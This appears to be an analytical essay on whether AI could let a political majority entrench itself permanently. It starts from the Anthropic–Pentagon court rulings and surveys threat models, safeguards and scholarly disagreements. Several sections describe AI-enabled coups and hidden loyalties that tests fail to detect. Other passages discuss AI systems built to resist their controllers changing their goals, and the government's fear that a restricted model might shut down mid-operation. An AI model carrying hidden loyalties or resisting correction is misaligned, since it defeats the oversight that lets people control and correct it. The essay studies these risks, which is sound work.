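In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban, which makes little sense if officials feared sabotage.

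On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the 2–1 majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important military operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

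The two rulings concern different laws, so the later one did not overturn Lin's. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

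### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who said in April that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon has also denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, so in its view the restriction addresses a problem that does not exist.

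The other, practical argument is that an army needs to know in advance what its tools will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who writes for a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier of essential technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The government's lawyer warned in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

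Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argues that "lawful" is too weak a limit, because existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Officials can already buy location records from data brokers, for example, and an AI system could combine them with other data into a profile of every American. Anthropic also thinks that Claude is not reliable enough for the two uses it prohibits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic says the appeals ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

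Each side is partly right. If Congress has considered a practice and allowed it, a company that forbids it replaces the decision of elected representatives with its own. But when no law addresses the practice, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the officials who want the surveillance, who are also the people most likely to benefit if it weakens their critics. The government's fear of a sudden shutdown is a good reason to choose another supplier or insist on reliable service, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

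Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the Pentagon from conducting mass surveillance. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others who had never raised such concerns. The competition that helps users find a less biased assistant also helps governments find a less scrupulous supplier, and heavy penalties for companies that refuse make such suppliers easier to find.

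A company's limits can also change whenever its managers or owners change their minds. Anthropic's limit on surveillance in this contract protected only Americans. Congress could prohibit the practice by law, which would cover every supplier and any system the government built itself. The public could then debate the limit and vote on the people who set it, although a later majority could repeal it.

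## What a permanent majority would require, and who is talking about which system

A later majority can repeal a limit on surveillance, but it can also undo most of what its predecessors did to stay in power. A majority that wanted to escape this would have to block persuasion, elections, exit and revolt all at once, and keep them blocked. It would need six things:

1. Its system reaches nearly everyone, because a view can survive and grow among the people it misses.
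2. The system finds organised opposition while the opposition is still small.
3. The system, or whoever runs it, has the power to stop that opposition.
4. The work does not depend on human staff who might refuse, warn the target or change sides.
5. No foreign rival can defeat the majority or set a tempting example, and dissenters have nowhere to go.
6. The people or systems in charge never change their minds.

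Total influence over opinion could replace some of these requirements. If nobody ever wanted change, as in MacAskill's imagined case of a ruler who designs citizens to agree, there would be no opposition to find or stop. A majority with less than total influence would still need to meet every requirement.

The table compares five arrangements. A compulsory assistant is one that a government licenses while blocking all others. Fixed rules are rules that AI systems enforce regardless of what voters decide.

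| Condition | One assistant among many | One compulsory assistant | AI watching, human police | Automated enforcement, real elections | Automated enforcement, fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches nearly everyone | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds organised opposition | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Can stop it | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Needs no staff who might refuse | Yes | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
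| No rival or exit | No | Only if worldwide | Only if worldwide | Only if worldwide | Only if worldwide |
| No change of mind | No | Disputed | No | No | Disputed |

### The disputed cells

A compulsory government assistant on every phone might not change many minds. People would still have relatives, memories and perhaps an open model on an old laptop, and in the experiments described earlier, most of a chatbot's influence faded within weeks. The assistant could detect a campaign whose members used it to draft leaflets, but people who knew this would plan in person. It could also refuse to help campaigners, but they worked without chatbots until a few years ago, so a refusal would stop them only if printing, banking and office work all went through the same assistant. The government would need officials to keep rival assistants out, and those officials might not enforce the ban. The government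 could reverse course by retraining the assistant at any time, but ministers who relied on it for advice might never want to.

Human police with AI surveillance can easily identify a dissenter who speaks at a rally. Whether they can identify hidden organisers is disputed, because a detector can produce more false suspects than officers have time to check. The "yes" for automated enforcement is based on the assumption that AI agents could investigate every suspect.

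Under real elections, an automated system could stop crimes but would have to leave lawful campaigns alone. That could still protect the majority if Marlinspike is right that perfectly enforcing a ban could keep voters from ever supporting the banned practice. Otherwise, the opposition will eventually win and take over the system, ending the majority's rule but leaving the constitution in place.

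Both automated arrangements depend on the AI systems being reliably loyal, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. They also depend on AI doing the supporting work, because any people who make the chips, repair the power stations or train the models can strike.

The fifth condition depends mostly on geography, because neither an AI assistant nor an AI police system gets rid of foreign countries. One country might outgrow the others without conquering them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a sequel to MacAskill's essay on lock-in, points out that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever first collected it on a large scale could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Space might also make it possible to leave again. In the discussion of *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, one participant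 suggested that fusion and other new technologies could let people move to colonies of their own.

Fixed rules are rated "disputed" on the last condition because AI systems may drift from their original goals, as writers on lock-in admit, and because somebody may keep the ability to rewrite the rules. If nobody can rewrite them, the majority cannot correct its own mistakes either.

### How demanding "permanent" is

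Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a war, a coup, a split or an election ends the majority's rule. The chance that its rule lasts 100 years is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that it lasts 1,000 years is about 0.004%.

| Yearly chance of upset | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Even odds of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 years |
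| 0.07% | 93% | 50% | about 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 years |

A government with a 1% yearly risk of losing power is unusually secure. It has even odds of lasting 69 years, about as long as the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union (74 years) or the Institutional Revolutionary Party ruled Mexico (71). To have even odds of lasting 1,000 years, its yearly risk must be near 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400. If the failure of any one of the six conditions would bring the majority down, each could fail only about once in 8,700 years.

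The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. Real risks come in clusters, such as when a leader dies during a recession. They may also fall as a regime gains more control, as MacAskill expects, or rise as its AI systems operate in situations their makers never tested.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk of losing the majority also raises its chance of lasting. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The majority then has about a 45% chance of lasting 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the 0.01% case. A constant risk equal to the average, about 0.5%, would give it only a 0.6% chance. So the record of fallen regimes is reassuring only to someone who is fairly sure that AI will not create a kind of regime that is much less likely to fall.

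### Whether the majority would keep control

A system that can defeat a minority without human help can also defeat a majority. Several writers therefore expect that a majority that built one would soon lose control of it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have had to pay attention to ordinary people because they depend on them. Citizens earn the income that states tax, staff government offices, obey most laws without being forced to, and serve in the army and police. If a government badly mistreats its soldiers' families, the soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while someone else does. An individual officer can also refuse an order. The paper suggests that this dependence may have restrained governments more than elections have.

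The main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, so they need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies and used AI police would be in a similar position, and it also would not need the human soldiers whom an oil-rich monarchy still has to pay.

Some historical evidence supports this. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-trained soldiers. The elite disliked the idea but had to compete. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* makes a similar argument about industry, which brought workers together in cities where they could strike, though it concedes that historians don't agree on what caused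 democracy. If rulers made concessions because they needed soldiers and factory workers, they might withdraw those concessions once they no longer need either group.

Xu's findings from China fit this argument too, since new surveillance there was followed by cuts in public services.

Elections could continue throughout, and a majority could win every one without governing. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, until neither voters nor politicians can follow what the government is doing. Duvenaud gives the example of jobs. He expects every candidate to promise to protect people from automation but none to have a workable way to do it, so voters will keep choosing a policy that is never carried out.

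Duvenaud expects competition between countries to push whichever party is in power towards disempowering the public. He is not particularly worried that one party will entrench itself. People without jobs would depend on government payments and have plenty of time to campaign for larger ones, and a state might not tolerate this. The state would also lose less by restricting people's movements if nobody had to go to work. Protesters would have fewer ways to resist. Canadian truck drivers who opposed a vaccine rule filled the capital with their vehicles for weeks, but if trucks drove themselves, there would be no drivers to hold such a protest.

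Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, doubted that competition would be fierce enough to overcome people's interest in defending their rights, at least while they still had wealth and could organise. Duvenaud agreed that a country like Britain would probably not turn autocratic immediately.

A stronger objection is that democracies already treat many people well without needing their work. Pensioners, for example, pay less tax than workers and do not serve in the army, but they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among working relatives whom the state does need. Norway is harder to explain that way. Duvenaud contrasts it with Saudi Arabia, which also grew rich on oil but did not share the money as widely. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so its voters already controlled the state when the money arrived.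 By analogy, a majority would be more likely to keep control of AI enforcement if it set the terms while the government still needed people.

### Faster ways to lose control

The majority could also lose its system suddenly. As Forethought summarises it, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three dangers. A leader could have AI systems built to obey that leader personally instead of the office. Someone could give the systems a hidden loyalty that tests do not detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons design to help the group seize power.

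Duvenaud says that today, someone who announces on the radio that they are the new president has to convince the soldiers, and anyone who knows a soldier can call to check. With an army of robots, whoever had administrator access would be in command, and the public might not be able to tell who that was. The fourth condition therefore works against the majority, because officers who can't refuse any order can't refuse a usurper's.

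The 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* extends this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, and assumes that the AI does what its controllers want. In its example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds an ASI and the head of the project decides to seize power. The ASI can defeat any troops the president sends to the data centre, and the agency can ignore any law Congress passes. The essay concludes that the likely result is a global dictatorship in all but name, whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds ASI first.

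This argument depends on there being a single superintelligence well ahead of everything else, and a controller who wants to rule. One reader of the essay pointed out that there might be many superintelligences. Another thought that officials would notice what the agency was about to achieve and step in beforehand, and added that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the United States. But Oppenheimer could not have taken over even if he had wanted to, because he needed thousands of people to build the bomb and the air force to drop it. A superintelligence would need fewer helpers, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

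### Divided control

One response is to make sure nobody controls the whole system. Forethought suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and securing it so well that even senior executives have limited access. Internationally, it suggests a joint project to build AGI, or giving America's democratic allies a larger share of the chip industry. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already make parts or machines the industry can hardly do without.

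Using several AI suppliers would protect a government against one supplier's hidden loyalties, but it would do much less to protect the public against a president who lawfully commanded all the systems. To protect the public, the courts or the legislature would need to be able, in practice, to switch some of those systems off.

The *By Strong Default* essay says that spreading AI widely could preserve democracy if progress were slow. This would require that many people control AI at each stage, and that no new generation be strong enough to defeat all the copies of the last one. Open models only about three months behind the best public ones partly meet the first requirement. Whether they meet the second depends on how much advantage a three-month lead gives, and on who owns the data centres, since a copy of a model is little use against an opponent with a thousand times more chips. The essay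 also says that wide distribution is probably not worth the extra danger from misuse.

Forethought proposes giving the public superintelligent advisers. Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope, because they could warn people early and help them act together. But he doubts that governments would let the advisers help organise an effective protest. He expects officials to have AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else gets a restricted version. The Chinese models that refuse to help people organise suggest he is right about some governments.

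### AI systems that obey the law

Another reply is to build AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has such a provision, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, quotes the passage comparing Claude's refusal to that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Automating the police removes the possibility that officers will refuse an order, but police AI built this way could refuse too.

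Making AI systems loyal to the law would work well against a president who ignored an election result. It would do little against a majority that followed the correct procedure to lengthen its own term, ban the largest opposition party or make it a crime to sign a petition. The AI systems would enforce those laws too, perhaps better than human officers would.

An AI system would need some standard above ordinary law to resist laws that would make a majority permanent. The University of Oxford (2026) published an expert comment noting that the values in Claude's constitution overlap with human rights such as privacy, equal treatment and political freedom, but that the constitution never uses the term "human rights". The 2023 version of the constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An international text would give an AI system a standard that no single majority could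 rewrite. It would also let the AI overrule an elected parliament, and people would disagree about when it should.

An AI system that protects democracy against its own controllers must also stop them from changing its goals. *By Strong Default* admits that nobody could then correct mistakes in the system's design. The AI might even rule out a better form of government that nobody has thought of yet. And a small group would still decide how to train it. The essay expresses the hope that the law could force developers to open their training to auditors before they became powerful enough to disobey it.

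### Elections that keep their force

Law can also make powers expire. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed much the same, writing that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". The satellite organisation Intelsat began under temporary agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later.

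Such a clause on AI policing would reverse the ruling party's usual advantage. The party can normally keep a surveillance system by blocking its repeal. If the system's authority lapsed, the party would have to win a new vote, and opponents with enough seats could end the system by refusing to renew it. But the system would have to switch off when its authority ran out, so the clause still depends on AI that obeys the law or on people who can shut it down.

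More frequent voting is a less certain remedy. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI will make it cheaper and easier for citizens to force a public vote, because it can draft the proposal and mobilise supporters. That could help a minority whose cause the main parties ignore. The article also warns that AI will weaken the public discussion that gives such votes their legitimacy. A vote changes policy only if the systems that run the state carry out the result.

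### Who has which system in mind

*The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that discussions of AI dictatorship mix up different threats, such as people using AI to rule and an AI ruling for itself, which makes it very hard to work out which safeguards would help. The debate about permanent majorities has the same problem, because optimists and pessimists often have different AI systems and different centuries in mind.

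| Writer | System | Capability assumed | Time span | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Assistants that learn from users | Roughly today's | Repeated rounds of training | Fear that beliefs lock in |
| LeCun | Assistants | Today's and their successors | The near future | Hopeful if there is variety |
| Marlinspike | Police who catch every offender | Mass data collection | Generations | Fears that law stops changing |
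| Weber | Surveillance with human officials | Today's | Years to decades | Doubts total control |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI in ordinary organisations | Fast progress without a sudden break | Decades | Doubt abrupt change |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI in place of workers, officials and police | Better than people at almost everything | Gradual, then irreversible | Fear that the public loses control |
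| *By Strong Default* essay | One superintelligence | Far above human | Sudden | Fears dictatorship |
| Finnveden and colleagues | Loyal AI that enforces stored values | Human level | At least millions of years | Consider lock-in feasible |

Some of these writers seem to disagree only because they are discussing different AI systems. LeCun thinks that a variety of assistants would protect democracy, while Finnveden and colleagues think that loyal AI could protect a regime for a very long time. Both could be right about the same country, which might have forty assistants, each with a different political leaning, and also AI police that arrest anyone who uses those assistants to plan a revolt.

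Weber and MacAskill don't contradict each other much either, because they describe different systems. Weber describes officials who miss things, buy incompatible software and are surprised by students on bicycles. MacAskill describes a hypothetical state that has replaced such officials with AI. Weber's account of China in 2025 is therefore little help in judging whether MacAskill's state is possible, and MacAskill's argument gives no reason to think that China already has one.

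Masley would object to a homogenising assistant even if the public could vote to replace it next year, so his disagreement with people who want chatbots to represent the majority is also separate from the question of permanence.

### Disagreements that remain

The most important remaining dispute is whether anyone can make AI systems reliably loyal. Weber has doubts, while Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for a dominant institution. Neither side can cite a real example, since no government has yet handed its police or army over to AI.

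Writers also disagree about how fast AI will advance and spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual adoption, which would give courts and legislatures time to respond. *By Strong Default* calls it extremely risky to count on slow progress, because the leading companies are trying to build AI that improves itself. Some evidence on this dispute can be observed in how police make arrests. If police forces keep requiring an officer to approve each arrest, as China's do, states still depend on people who might refuse. A force dropping this requirement would be good evidence for the pessimists.

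It is also unclear why governments treat people well. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, democratic institutions will weaken as the state's need for workers and soldiers declines, however good their formal rules are. If Norway is a better guide than Saudi Arabia, strong institutions can survive the change. The two explanations make different predictions about countries that get most of their tax revenue from AI, but no such country exists yet.

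Even when people specify which system they mean, two of the earlier disputes also remain. One is whether an assistant's influence builds up over years of use. The other is whether strict enforcement of a bad law leads voters to repeal it or stops them from seeing what they are missing.

The last disagreement is about what people should want. Forethought would keep most big decisions temporary because nobody yet knows enough to make them well. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people want their values to last almost by definition, since someone who doesn't mind losing a value hardly holds it. He would preserve only broad values and leave the details open. But majorities don't always agree with later generations about which values are broad and which are details. In 1996, many of the Americans who opposed same-sex marriage would have called their view of marriage a broad value.
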